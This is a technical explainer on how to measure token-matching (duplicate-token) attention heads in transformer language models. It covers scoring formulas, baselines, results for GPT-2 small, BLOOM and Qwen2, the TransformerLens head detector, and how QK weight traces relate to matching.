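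One simple remedy is to report GR separately for content words, function words and punctuation. Another is to calculate the share for each distinct token and then average the shares, so that "photo" and the comma count equally. Either would show whether "victim" and "photo" were typical of the heads in which people noticed them.

We also have to decide how to treat words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in the labelled text on which Clark and colleagues tested individual heads. To get attention between whole words, they summed the attention *to* a word's pieces and averaged the attention *from* them, so each row still sums to 1. GR would work unchanged on the resulting matrix, with "same word" as the predicate, and two unrelated words would no longer match just because they end in the same piece.

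### The summarizer's markers

BERTSum makes the problem worse because it puts a start marker before every sentence, while ordinary BERT has only one at the beginning of the input. BERTSum uses the vector at each marker to decide whether the sentence belongs in the summary. It also puts a separator after every sentence. An article with 20 sentences therefore contains 20 identical start markers and 20 identical separators, and the predicate as printed does not exclude them.

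Clark and colleagues found that separators received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of ordinary BERT. Most of their texts were 128 tokens long with two separators, so an even spread would have given the pair about 1/64 of the attention. The separators gave more than 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other. If the 20 separators in a 512-token article did the same, they would add about 0.035 to a head's GR without any contribution from the words.

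Attention to separators may be the least useful part of what the head does. Clark and colleagues measured how much a small change in each attention weight would affect the model's error. From layer 5 on, the effect was very small for attention to separators.

Attention between start markers is harder to dismiss because each marker holds information about its sentence. A head that connects them could be comparing sentences, which would be useful for summarization, but GR would still count this as token matching. The topic model has only one start marker, which could partly explain why high-GR heads were more prominent in the summarizer. Recalculating the scores without the markers would test this idea and take little compute.

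### Longer documents repeat more

The upper limit of the printed formula is the share of tokens that are repeated, which rises with text length. Writing the ten-token sentence out twice makes every token repeated, so the limit rises from 0.5 to 1 even though the vocabulary and the heads are unchanged.

The summarizer read up to 512 tokens of each article, while the topic model read 128 tokens on either side of a possible boundary. News articles and Wikipedia pages about cities also repeat words at different rates. The summarizer would therefore probably have a higher GR even if its heads matched tokens no more strongly than the topic model's. Dividing by the number of repeated tokens removes most of this difference.

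The baseline also differs between patterns. In the topic model, the two contexts are about equally long, so a head with uniform attention puts about half of each token's attention on that token's own context and gets a GR of about 0.5 for the within-context pattern. The same head gets about 0.004 for the previous-token pattern, since only one of roughly 256 positions is the previous token. A GR of 0.3 would therefore be unremarkable for the within-context pattern but very strong for the previous-token pattern.

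### What to compare the score with

Uniform attention is the easiest baseline. It depends only on the tokens, so it can be calculated for each document without running the model. Vig and Belinkov used this kind of baseline for grammar, the share of all word pairs that are grammatically related. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) did the same for models trained on proteins. It measured how much of a head's attention connects parts of a protein that touch when the protein folds, and compared that share with the share of all pairs that touch. It also corrected for the number of heads tested, because a few of 144 heads will look unusual by chance, and reported the best heads of null models as controls.

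Xu expressed the comparison as a ratio, dividing the attention that a head gives to its target by 1/(*T* − *k*), where *T* is the number of tokens in view and *k* is the number of targets. Xu assigned a head to a class such as "duplicate-token" or "self" only if its ratio for that class was at least 30, and chose the class with the highest ratio. Separating these two classes avoids confusing duplicate-token heads with identity heads. To see what ratios arise by chance, Xu also measured attention to randomly chosen positions, 500 times per model. In the five models of the main comparison, 99% of these ratios were below 2.

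A ratio also depends on sequence length. If a token has one match, a head that puts all its attention on that match scores 9 in a ten-token sentence and 511 in a 512-token one. For a token with several matches, such as a "the" with 24 other copies, the ratio also depends on whether one sums or averages the attention to them. Both methods give the same result in Xu's artificial test sequences, where the token has one earlier copy.

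Uniform attention is also a weak opponent, because almost no real head attends uniformly. A stricter test is to shuffle the token labels. Run the model on the original document and keep the attention matrix. Then assign the document's tokens to its positions at random, recalculate GR, and repeat this many times. The number of copies of each token stays the same, and so does the head's attention, but the connection between them is gone. (Running the model on the shuffled text would be a different experiment, since the attention would change too.)

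In the ten-token sentence, 8 of the 90 ordered pairs of different positions hold matching tokens. A perfect matcher that never attends to its own position would score 0.5 before shuffling and average about 0.09 after. The identity head scores 0.5 both times, because a position matches itself whatever its label. Shuffling can therefore distinguish identity heads from matching heads even if the formula still includes the diagonal.

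Shuffling the tokens doesn't distinguish the head that spreads its attention over punctuation from a real matcher. It moves the commas away from the positions that receive the attention, so the punctuation head's score falls too. A better comparison here is with the head's own average row. We replace every token's attention with the average attention that each position receives, then recalculate GR. The punctuation head's score stays at 0.046 because all its tokens already attend in the same way. With the diagonal left out, the perfect matcher's score falls from 0.5 to 0.08.

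None of these baselines rules out every alternative. Vig and Belinkov found that head 4.11 in GPT-2 small had the highest score for grammatical relations, with 42% of its attention on related words. But it is a previous-token head, and neighbouring words in their data had a 42% chance of being grammatically related, so it got its score without using grammar. They caught this by measuring how much a head's attention changes from one text to the next. For head 4.11, this was 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

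Matching tokens are rarely next to each other, so a previous-token head would have a low GR score. A head that attends broadly across the current paragraph could score higher, because writers tend to repeat a word several times in one passage and then stop using it. Shuffling the labels only within each paragraph would keep this clustering and give a fairer baseline.

### Does the average describe most documents?

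A GR of 0.3 could mean that the head gives 30% of its attention to matching tokens in every article, or that it gives 60% in half of the articles and none in the rest. The pattern holds across the dataset only in the first case.

*The heads hypothesis* (2021) raised this objection to averages in work on BERT's heads. It scored each head on each input by how strongly the head's attention favoured the tokens relevant to a particular role. It then used a statistical test to check whether the head's mean score over all inputs was above a threshold, and assigned the role only if the head passed. A head with a high average but very uneven scores could fail.

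This is of limited help for GR, because with thousands of articles the average is so precise that a head only slightly above the threshold would pass easily, even if its scores varied a lot. Whether a head passes then depends almost entirely on the choice of threshold. The share of articles in which a head scores above its shuffled baseline would be more informative. A result such as 95% of articles would directly answer whether five articles were representative, and it needs no calculation beyond those already made for GR.

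### What a high score establishes

If a head scores well above these baselines with the diagonal left out, we can reasonably conclude that it generally attends to other copies of the current token on this kind of text. This is stronger evidence than a handful of attention maps. Luger and colleagues write that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, which is a good reason to measure it on thousands of documents. News articles are still only one kind of text, and a head could behave differently on code or poetry.

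We can't tell from a high score why a head attends to a matching token, because two occurrences of "photo" share a meaning and often a context as well as a spelling. The score also doesn't count attention between "photo" and "picture". Luger and colleagues found the same limitation in their induction score, which was still useful in later layers but did not track heads that match tokens by sound or meaning.

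The score also does not show that the model uses the attention, as BERT's attention to separator tokens illustrates. Li and colleagues' importance scores help, but they would be just as high if the head's effect came from the attention that GR does not count. Xu treats a measured pattern only as a candidate, and calls a group of heads causal only if removing them makes the model much worse than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

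Some of the uncertainty about why a head attends to matching tokens comes from using natural text. The duplicate score instead measures attention on a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, which has no topic or sentence structure.

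## Measuring the pattern on repeated random tokens

To measure the duplicate score, Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and wrote the sequence out twice. A four-token version might be "lamp seven Oslo blue lamp seven Oslo blue". In the full-length sequence, every token in the second half has a copy exactly 100 positions earlier, and little besides the repetition would lead a head to attend to that copy.

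The method comes from Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads. *Some common confusion about induction heads* explains that they chose sequences of repeated random tokens because copying is one of the few useful ways to predict the next token in them. No strategy beats chance in the first half of the sequence, but induction does in the second half, where the tokens repeat. The same sequences also work for measuring duplicate-token heads.

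### Three scores from one sequence

Wang and colleagues calculated three scores for every head, each an average of attention weights at a fixed distance.

| Score | Where the token at position *i* attends | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate score | Its earlier copy | *i* − 100 |
| Induction score | The token after its earlier copy | *i* − 99 |
| Previous-token score | The token just before it | *i* − 1 |

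The duplicate score uses only the second half of the sequence, because tokens in the first half have no earlier copy:

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=101}^{200}\alpha^{(h)}_{i,\,i-100}$$

A score of 1 means every repeated token attends only to its earlier copy. Uniform attention gives about 0.007. A head's duplicate and induction scores can't both be close to 1, because they use the same rows of attention weights and each row sums to 1. This makes it easy to tell apart two kinds of head that look alike on an attention map.

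### GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues selected their heads for their effect on name prediction, so random tokens provided an independent check. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which they classed as duplicate-token heads, were among the three with the highest duplicate scores. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the two highest previous-token scores, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 had two of the five highest induction scores. These two induction heads were also among the 20 heads that most raised the score of the correct next token.

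Head 0.10 failed the test. In the name sentences it attended from the second "John" to the first, but some of its attention also went to the tokens in between, so Wang and colleagues called it a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head. On ordinary web text, they found that it mostly attended to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it attended to the earlier occurrence. It also matched tokens only over a short range. Either limit could explain the failure, since a random draw contains few names and the copies are 100 positions apart.

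Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the measurement with 128 sequences. They drew tokens only from vocabulary entries 0 to 20,000, because higher-numbered entries tend to be rarer. This range leaves out most of GPT-2's known "glitch tokens", such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which were so rare in training that the model never learned good vectors for them. They also averaged each head's diagonal cells to get an identity score for that head.

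The table shows both scores for eight heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues list only the top ten heads for each score, so only an upper limit is known for any score outside the top ten.

| Head | Duplicate score | Identity score |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.639 |
| Head 3.0 | 0.660 | 0.163 |
| Head 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.918 |
| Head 7.1 | 0.045 | at most 0.163 |
| Head 1.11 | 0.030 | 0.900 |
| Head 0.3 | at most 0.023 | 0.966 |
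| Head 4.7 | at most 0.023 | 0.358 |
| Head 0.10 | at most 0.023 | 0.235 |

Yamagiwa and colleagues classed the first three as duplicate-token heads, replacing head 0.10 with head 0.5. They note that the original plot by Wang and colleagues already showed a high score for head 0.5 and a low one for head 0.10. The third score is about three times the fourth, which separates the top three from the rest. But the drop from second to third is even larger, and head 0.1 puts only 13% of its attention on an earlier copy.

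All three heads are in layers 0 and 3. Previous-token heads are mostly in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, and induction heads are in the middle and late layers.

### What the heads do with the rest of their attention

The two scores are more informative together than alone. The identity score is an average over all 200 positions, and the duplicate score is an average over the last 100.

In the second half, head 0.5 gives 0.703 of its attention to the earlier copy, which leaves at most 0.297 for the current token. The identity score could not exceed (1 + 0.297)/2, or about 0.65, even if every token in the first half attended only to itself. The measured score of 0.639 is close to this limit, so the head must attend almost entirely to the current token when that token is new. When the token is a repeat, about 70% of the attention goes to the earlier copy and nearly all the rest goes to the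 current token.

By the same calculation, head 0.1 keeps at least 84% of its attention on the current token even when an earlier copy exists. On these sequences it is mostly an identity head with some token matching. It may match more strongly at shorter distances, since Wang and colleagues saw it attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence in their sentences.

By contrast, when a token is new, head 3.0 gives it at most a third of its attention on average. The rest probably goes to the first token, the usual attention sink.

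Head 1.11 matched repeated words in Balogh's sentences, but on random tokens it attends almost only to the current token. Perhaps it matches words only in a meaningful context, or perhaps 100 positions is too far.

### How the identity score exposed head 4.7

Head 4.7 first drew attention because of its weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues were comparing heads with a measure called the Projection Kernel, which needs no text. Each of a head's four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) reads from or writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's 768-dimensional vectors. The Projection Kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap:

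$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The θs are the principal angles between the two subspaces, ordered from smallest to largest. PK is 64 if the subspaces are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular, and about 5.3 on average for random subspaces. A large overlap between one head's output and a later head's keys suggests that the later head can read the earlier head's output.

Head 4.7 was a hub, in that its value weights overlapped with the outputs of many earlier heads and its output weights overlapped with the keys of many later ones. One would expect these overlaps in a head that reads the vector at its own position and passes the information on, so Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that it was an identity head and measured its identity score to check.

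The result, 0.358, is the sixth highest in the model. It supports the guess, but less strongly than the scores of 0.9 or more for heads 0.3, 0.1 and 1.11, because nearly two thirds of the head's attention goes elsewhere. On random tokens, the head pays very little attention to earlier copies, but it could still be a weak duplicate-token head on natural text.

### Two other small models

Yamagiwa and colleagues ran the same tests on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, language models that each have about four times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The table lists the heads they classed as duplicate-token heads.

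| Model | Layers × heads | Duplicate-token heads and their scores | Next highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 0.5 (0.703), 3.0 (0.660), 0.1 (0.133) | 0.045 |
| BLOOM-560M | 24 × 16 | 6.14 (0.323), 11.10 (0.209), 1.14 (0.187), 3.12 (0.161) | 0.054 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 24 × 14 | 7.7 (0.893), 5.1 (0.863), 1.1 (0.837), 5.0 (0.782), 12.2 (0.617) | 0.282 |

In all three models, only a handful of heads match tokens. The matching is strongest in Qwen, where four heads put more than three quarters of their attention on a repeated token's earlier copy. Two of these four, heads 5.0 and 5.1, are not entirely separate examples because they use the same set of keys. Each Qwen layer has 14 heads that share two sets of keys.

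In both larger models, the matching heads are spread from layer 1 to about the middle, so they are less concentrated at the start than in GPT-2 small. Only one of BLOOM's four heads and two of Qwen's five appear in the earlier study of name prediction that Yamagiwa and colleagues used for their labels. Random tokens therefore seem to be a good way to find matching heads that a single task does not reveal.

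### A gap of exactly 100

In this design, the earlier copy is always 100 positions back, so a head that attended to that position whatever the tokens were would also get a duplicate score of 1. Such a head is possible because GPT-2 has a separate vector for every position, though it would be odd for a model to learn one. A simple control is to fill the second half with new random tokens. A fixed-distance head would still attend 100 positions back, but a head that matches tokens would not.

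A more likely problem is that the score measures matching at only one distance. Head 0.10 shows what this can miss, and BLOOM may be a larger example. BLOOM encodes position with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, at a different rate for each head in a layer. At a distance of 100, the reduction is about 71 for head 0 in a layer and about 0.4 for head 15. After the softmax, a reduction of 71 effectively rules out attention that far back.

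The published scores fit this explanation. All ten BLOOM heads with the highest duplicate scores are numbered 9 or higher within their layers, while seven of the top ten previous-token heads are numbered 0. A low-numbered head could reliably match tokens five positions apart and still have a duplicate score near zero.

The neighbouring tokens also repeat. In "lamp seven Oslo blue lamp seven Oslo blue", both copies of "Oslo" follow "seven". A head in a later layer might attend from the second "Oslo" to the first because both follow the same token, using information that a previous-token head had copied into both positions. The duplicate score would count this as token matching.

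Shuffling the second half would deal with all these problems. Each token in it would still have one earlier copy, but the distance would vary from 1 to 199 and the neighbours would usually differ. Plotting the results by distance would then show how far back each head can match. Varying the length of the repeated sequence would also change the distance, but it would leave the neighbours the same.

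Shuffling would still not separate exact matching from semantic matching. To tell them apart, one could replace some of the second copies with close variants, such as the same word capitalized.

### The same measure on natural text

The global relevance score (GR) can be adapted to models like GPT-2. The adapted version counts only attention to earlier copies, and averages only over tokens that have one:

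$$GR_{\text{left}}(h) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{1}{|R_x|}\sum_{i \in R_x}\;\sum_{j<i,\;x_j = x_i}\alpha_{i,j}^{(x,h)}$$

$R_x$ is the set of positions in document *x* whose token has already occurred, and *X* contains only documents with at least one such position. This formula is not from Li and colleagues.

In the ten-token sentence "the photo shows the dog and the photo is old", $R_x$ contains three positions: the second "the" (4), the third "the" (7) and the second "photo" (8). With uniform attention, position 4 gives 1/4 of its attention to earlier copies of its token, position 7 gives 2/7 and position 8 gives 1/8. The average is 0.22. A perfect duplicate-token head scores 1 and an identity head scores 0.

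On the repeated random sequence, $R_x$ is the second half and each token in it has one earlier copy, so the formula becomes the duplicate score. (A random draw occasionally contains the same token twice, but this changes very little.) The same measure therefore works for both kinds of text, and any difference in the results comes from the text.

A head that always attends to the first token would still score 0.67 on the ten-token sentence. Adding a special start marker before the text solves this, because the head would then attend to the marker, which matches no other token.

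### The detector in TransformerLens

TransformerLens, a software library that many researchers use to study language models, has a similar measure built in. A function in its *transformer_lens.head_detector* module scores every head in a model against one of three patterns: previous-token, duplicate-token or induction. The user can supply ordinary text or any other sequence.

The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) marks every earlier copy of a token, at any distance, but not the token itself. The default score is the share of the head's total attention that falls on the marked pairs. This is close to the adapted GR, but it divides by all of the head's attention rather than only the attention from repeated tokens. A perfect duplicate-token head would score about 0.5 on a repeated random sequence and 0.3 on the ten-token sentence. These scores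 are not directly comparable with published duplicate scores, which can reach 1.

Excluding attention to the current token can change the results a great deal, because it removes that attention from the total. Yamagiwa and colleagues' scores are enough to calculate the effect on their sequences.

| Head | Duplicate score | Detector, default | Detector, current token excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
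| Head 3.0 | 0.660 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Head 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

With the option on, head 0.1 looks like a much better matcher than head 3.0, though it gives earlier copies a fifth as much attention. The 0.81 is correct, but it measures only the share going to an earlier copy out of the little attention that isn't on the current token. The default is safer for finding matching heads.

The function also offers a second score, based on the difference between the head's attention and the pattern, and the documentation recommends it for precise work. This score works poorly for duplicate-token heads because, when a token has no earlier copy, its row in the pattern is all zeros, but the head's attention in that row must still sum to 1. On the ten-token sentence, even a perfect head would score 0.2, although a score of 1 is meant to indicate a perfect match.

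If the user passes a list of texts and the name of a built-in pattern, the April 2026 code ignores any options the user sets and scores each text with the default settings. A researcher who wants to exclude the first token has to score the texts one at a time and average the results.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A head can score well on random tokens and poorly on natural text, or the reverse, and one reason is that token frequencies differ. Random tokens are drawn uniformly from GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary entries, so any particular entry, such as " the", appears about once in 500 sequences. In an article, "the" and the comma make up a large share of all repeats. A head that matched only these would have a respectable GR and a duplicate score near zero, while a head that matched everything except common words and punctuation would have a duplicate score near 1 and a much lower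 GR.

Natural text also gives a head more to attend to. A head that connects verbs with their subjects may have few good candidates in a random sequence and attend to matching tokens instead, which it would rarely do in a real sentence. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that random sequences are unlike anything in a model's training data. A high score on them therefore shows that a head can attend to matching tokens, but not how often it does so in natural text.

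A low duplicate score on random tokens is good evidence that a head is not a general matcher, but only weak evidence that it never matches. Head 0.10, for example, does match tokens, but only under conditions that the random sequences rarely meet.

The two tests are most convincing when they agree. Random tokens have no topic or paragraphs, so a high score on them can't come from attention to either, as it could on natural text. If the score is also high on natural text, the pattern isn't just an artefact of strange input. Where the tests disagree, scoring the natural text separately by word type and distance would often show why.

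The induction score that Luger and colleagues used on Claude Haiku 3.5 already uses ordinary text instead of repeated random strings, and the adapted GR would do the same for duplicate-token heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion parameters, so their results do not show whether token matching is also limited to a handful of heads in larger models.

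## How a head's weights can produce token matching

Attention scores show only that a head matches tokens. Much of the explanation for how it does so comes from the trace, a single number calculated from the head's weights without running the model on a text.

### The QK and OV matrices

Let *x* be the vector at the position that attends, and *y* the vector at a position that can receive attention. The head multiplies *x* by its query matrix and *y* by its key matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. Elhage and colleagues combine the two matrices into one:

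$$(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y) = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y = x^\top W y$$

*W* is the QK matrix, and dividing $x^\top W y$ by √*d* gives the attention score. In GPT-2 small, *W* is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because the queries and keys have only 64 entries each. One head can therefore compare vectors along at most 64 directions.

The OV matrix is the product of the output and value matrices, $W_O W_V$, and determines what the head copies from the vectors it attends to. The QK matrix therefore doesn't determine what the head does with a match. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) found that some heads in a small GPT-style model have a QK matrix that resembles the identity matrix and an OV matrix that resembles the negative identity matrix, so they attend to similar vectors and subtract them.

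In the first layer, if we ignore position, *x* and *y* are just token embeddings (the vectors the model stores for its vocabulary entries). We can calculate the score for every pair of entries, which for GPT-2 gives a table of about 2.5 billion numbers. A head that matches tokens should have its largest scores on the diagonal, where each token is paired with itself.

### Why a large trace favours matching

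The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. To see how it affects matching, write out the score entry by entry:

$$x^\top W y = \sum_{a,b} W_{ab}\,x_a\,y_b$$

Suppose that the entries of the embeddings average zero over the vocabulary, have the same variance σ², and are uncorrelated with each other. If *y* is a copy of *x*, the product $x_a x_b$ averages σ² when *a* = *b* and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of *W* contributes. If *y* is an unrelated token, every product averages zero:

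$$\mathbb{E}[x^\top W x] = \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(W), \qquad \mathbb{E}[x^\top W y] = 0$$

A large positive trace therefore gives copies higher scores than unrelated tokens, on average.

Unrelated tokens can still score well by chance. Suppose *W* gives weight *a* to each of 64 directions and zero to the rest, and σ = 1. A token then scores 64*a* on average with its copy, and its scores with unrelated tokens have a standard deviation of about 8*a*. The copy's score is about eight standard deviations above the average for unrelated tokens, so few of the other tokens in a 512-token document would score nearly as high.

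In a two-dimensional example, four tokens have the embeddings "photo" = (1, 1), "dog" = (1, −1), "old" = (−1, 1) and "is" = (−1, −1). Across these tokens, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. If *W* is three times the identity matrix, its trace is 6. Every token then scores 6 with its own copy, −6 with the token that has the opposite embedding, and 0 with the other two.

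Now take another matrix with a trace of 6:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 2\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Attending token | "photo" | "dog" | "old" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "photo" | 10 | 4 | −4 | −10 |
| "dog" | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| "old" | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| "is" | −10 | −4 | 4 | 10 |

The diagonal still averages 6 and every row still averages 0. But "dog" scores 4 with "photo" and only 2 with another "dog", so a head with this matrix would match "photo" correctly and "dog" incorrectly. The trace reflects how strongly tokens match themselves on average, and some tokens may behave differently.

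Real embeddings also break the assumptions. If their entries have covariance matrix Σ, a token's average score with a copy of itself is tr(*W*Σ) rather than σ² tr(*W*), so directions in which tokens vary a lot contribute more. This correction could be large, because Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in larger models mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions. A QK matrix could have a large trace that comes mainly from directions in which the embeddings hardly vary.

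The same quantity appears in a theoretical result from *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (Bao, Hataya and Karakida, 2024). They modelled a text as a random walk, in which each vector is the previous one plus a random step, so positions near the end have the most in common with the last position. Using a linear approximation to the softmax, they showed that a positive tr(*W*Σ) shifts the last position's attention towards late positions, and a negative one shifts it towards early positions. No two vectors in this model are identical, so a positive trace favours similar vectors in general, and exact copies benefit because they are the most similar vectors available.

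Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) changed the trace directly in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* by adding a trainable multiple of the identity matrix, *aI*, to each head's QK matrix. In a model with 768-dimensional vectors, this changes the trace by 768*a*. Their tasks depend on which symbols are equal, such as telling "AA" from "AB", and the test uses symbols that never appeared in training. Ordinary transformers can learn such tasks, but the modified ones needed about a tenth as much data. Some experiments also changed the OV matrix, so the gain is not always due to the trace alone.

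### How large the gap in scores must be

A higher score for copies is not enough, because the unrelated tokens are so numerous. Suppose *m* of the *n* tokens in view are copies, and that each copy's score is higher than every other token's by a gap *g*. The softmax then gives the copies a total share of

$$A = \frac{m\,e^{g}}{m\,e^{g} + n - m}$$

Solving for the gap gives

$$g = \ln\frac{A}{1-A} + \ln\frac{n-m}{m}$$

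If 4 of 512 tokens are copies, they receive half of the attention when their scores exceed those of the other tokens by 4.8, and 90% when the gap is about 7.0. At a gap of 2, they receive less than 6%. A head with a positive but modest trace may therefore show no visible matching in a long document.

In GPT-2, √*d* is 8, so a gap of 7.0 in the scores requires a gap of about 56 in $x^\top W y$. Each doubling of the text's length adds about 0.7 to the required score gap. With 4 copies among 8,192 tokens, the score gap has to be 9.8 for the same 90%.

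With the gap fixed at 7.0 and the text at 512 tokens, the number of copies has the following effect:

| Copies | Total attention on copies | Attention on each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 82% | 41% |
| 4 | 90% | 23% |
| 8 | 95% | 12% |

The total attention on the copies saturates because the first copy already receives most of it. Going from four copies to eight adds only 5 percentage points. Identical tokens also have similar values, at least in early layers, so the head's output changes little. The output can therefore show that a token is repeated, but it gives a much weaker indication of how many times. Lu and colleagues measured this kind of saturation in a ranking model.

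These figures assume that all unrelated tokens have the same score. If their scores vary, the highest-scoring ones get a disproportionate share of the attention because softmax exponentiates the scores. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the copies' score and the average unrelated score must be 0.5 larger to keep the copies' share the same.

### The token's own position

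The current token is also a copy of itself, so a head can favour the earlier copy only if something besides the token separates the two. Position does separate them, but it does not automatically help the earlier copy. In GPT-2's first layer, the vector at position *i* is a token embedding *t* plus a position embedding $p_i$. If we ignore the normalization step before the attention layer, the earlier copy at position *j* beats the current token by

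$$(t+p_i)^\top W(t+p_j) - (t+p_i)^\top W(t+p_i) = (t+p_i)^\top W(p_j-p_i)$$

The token embedding on the attended side has cancelled out, so which copy scores higher depends on how *W* treats their positions. If *W* raises the score for similar positions as it does for similar tokens, the current position scores higher, because $p_i$ is most similar to itself. For the earlier copy to score higher, *W* has to raise the score for similarity in the directions that hold token identity and lower it for similarity in those that hold position.

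*Reformer* (2020) describes this problem in a more efficient transformer that uses the same vector as both query and key. A token's score with itself was almost always higher than its score with any other position, so the model uses a mask to prevent a token from attending to itself unless it has nothing else to attend to. Ordinary transformers have no such mask, so their heads must learn to avoid self-attention using position or some other signal.

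Many newer models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the score depends on the distance between tokens. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proved that a single head can use this rotation to attend almost entirely to the current position or to the previous one, and that a head without any position encoding can do neither on its own. The rotation could also reduce attention to the current position. If a pair of dimensions contributes −*c* cos(θΔ) to the score, where Δ is the distance, θ is the angle per position and *c* is a positive number, its contribution is lowest at a distance of zero.

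#### What trained heads do

In GPT-2 small, the first-layer heads favour the earlier copy only partly or not at all. *Positional kernels of attention heads* splits each key into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content. In the first layer, the positional part alone gives the attention pattern the head would have if every position held the same token. It therefore also shows how a matching head divides its attention among copies.

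This pattern is close to uniform for head 0.5. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* accordingly describes the head as splitting its attention about evenly between a token and its earlier copy. For heads 0.1 and 0.10, the pattern fades with distance, which favours the current token and nearby copies over distant ones.

The ratio of two attention weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so we can use Yamagiwa and colleagues' measurements on random tokens to estimate how the scores of the earlier copy and the current token differ. Head 0.5 gave 70% of its attention to the earlier copy, leaving at most 30% for the current token, so the copy's score was higher by at least 0.8. Nearly all the rest went to the current token, so the copy's advantage was small. Head 0.1 gave 13% to the earlier copy, and its identity score implies that it gave at least 84%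 to the current token, whose score was therefore higher by at least 1.8.

Head 7.7 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct suppresses the diagonal more clearly. It gave 89% of its attention to the earlier copy, so that copy's score must have been at least 2.1 higher than the current token's. Qwen2 uses the rotary encoding, which could let the head distinguish the two copies, although the attention scores alone don't show that it does. BLOOM's distance penalty lowers the scores of earlier copies, which may be one reason its best head gave an earlier copy only 32% of its attention.

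If an earlier head has marked the vector of the second "photo" as a repeat, the two "photo"s differ in more than position. A head in a later layer could then avoid the current token by giving lower attention scores to tokens with that mark. Head 3.0 in GPT-2 small might work this way, but the measurements do not establish it.

#### Does the model need to avoid the diagonal?

An even split of attention between a token and its earlier copy may be enough to detect the copy. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* works out what the OV matrix receives from a head like 0.5. If "photo" occurs at positions 200 and 500, the matrix receives the embedding of "photo" plus the average of the two position embeddings. If "photo" occurs only at 500, the matrix receives the same token embedding plus the position embedding for 500. The difference indicates that an earlier copy exists and roughly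 how far back it is.

According to the post, neuron 1168 in the same layer responds to this difference. Its input from head 0.5 rises by about 1.0 for every 100 tokens of average distance to the copies. It tends to activate on words that recur about once a paragraph, but not on very common words, whose copies are too close together. The post does not establish whether later layers use this neuron. Even so, the result shows that a head can pass on useful information about a repeated token while giving half of its attention to the current token.

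### What later layers match

After the first layer, the vector at each position can be written as *t* + *c*, where *t* is the token embedding and *c* is everything else, including information from other parts of the text. The score between two positions then has four terms:

$$t_i^\top W t_j + t_i^\top W c_j + c_i^\top W t_j + c_i^\top W c_j$$

The first term compares the tokens and the last compares their contexts. As later layers add to *c*, the last term can dominate. The representations of "bank" in "river bank" and "bank loan" become less alike, while those of "photo" and "picture" become more alike if the words occur in similar sentences. A QK matrix that would match identical tokens at the input may therefore match meanings in a later layer. This agrees with Vast and colleagues' finding that exact matching occurs in earlier layers than semantic matching in ranking models.

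The added information can also be the identity of the previous token, which induction heads use. Elhage and colleagues explain that an induction head, like a duplicate-token head, needs a QK matrix that matches identical tokens. Distinguishing the two kinds of head by their weights therefore requires including the previous-token head's OV matrix in the calculation.

Another kind of match occurs in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which attends to earlier occurrences of a token the model is about to predict. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested whether the head's QK matrix simply matches similar vectors, which was plausible because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. It calculated scores for the whole vocabulary, with the vector for predicting a token on the attending side and the first layer's representation of a token on the attended side. Identical tokens stood out much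 less when it repeated the calculation with the same kind of representation on both sides, so the head specifically compares a prediction with an earlier token.

### Testing trained weights

Wang and colleagues wanted to run a similar test on the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small but didn't have time. They suggested that the QK matrix acts as a "collision detector", giving a high score when both positions hold the same token. They also planned to check whether the OV matrix copies position information. The post on duplicate-token neurons supports the OV idea for head 0.5, but it doesn't report how often a token's best match in the full vocabulary is itself.

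In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick tried a small version of the first check on BERT, multiplying the embeddings of four words by the QK matrices of the 48 heads in the first four layers and finding the vocabulary entries closest to each result. For head 2.6, the closest entries to "couch" were "couch" itself, with a cosine similarity of 0.23, and "sofa", with 0.20, so the head's weights favour a match but hardly distinguish the same word from a synonym. Other heads gave entirely different results. For head 1.1, the closest entry was BERT's start marker. One word is not enough to classify head 2.6, and the method leaves out position.

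To make many heads easier to compare, Elhage and colleagues used a summary number based on eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions it leaves unchanged. Matching requires mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas random matrices have about as many negative as positive ones. In a two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both their QK and OV calculations.

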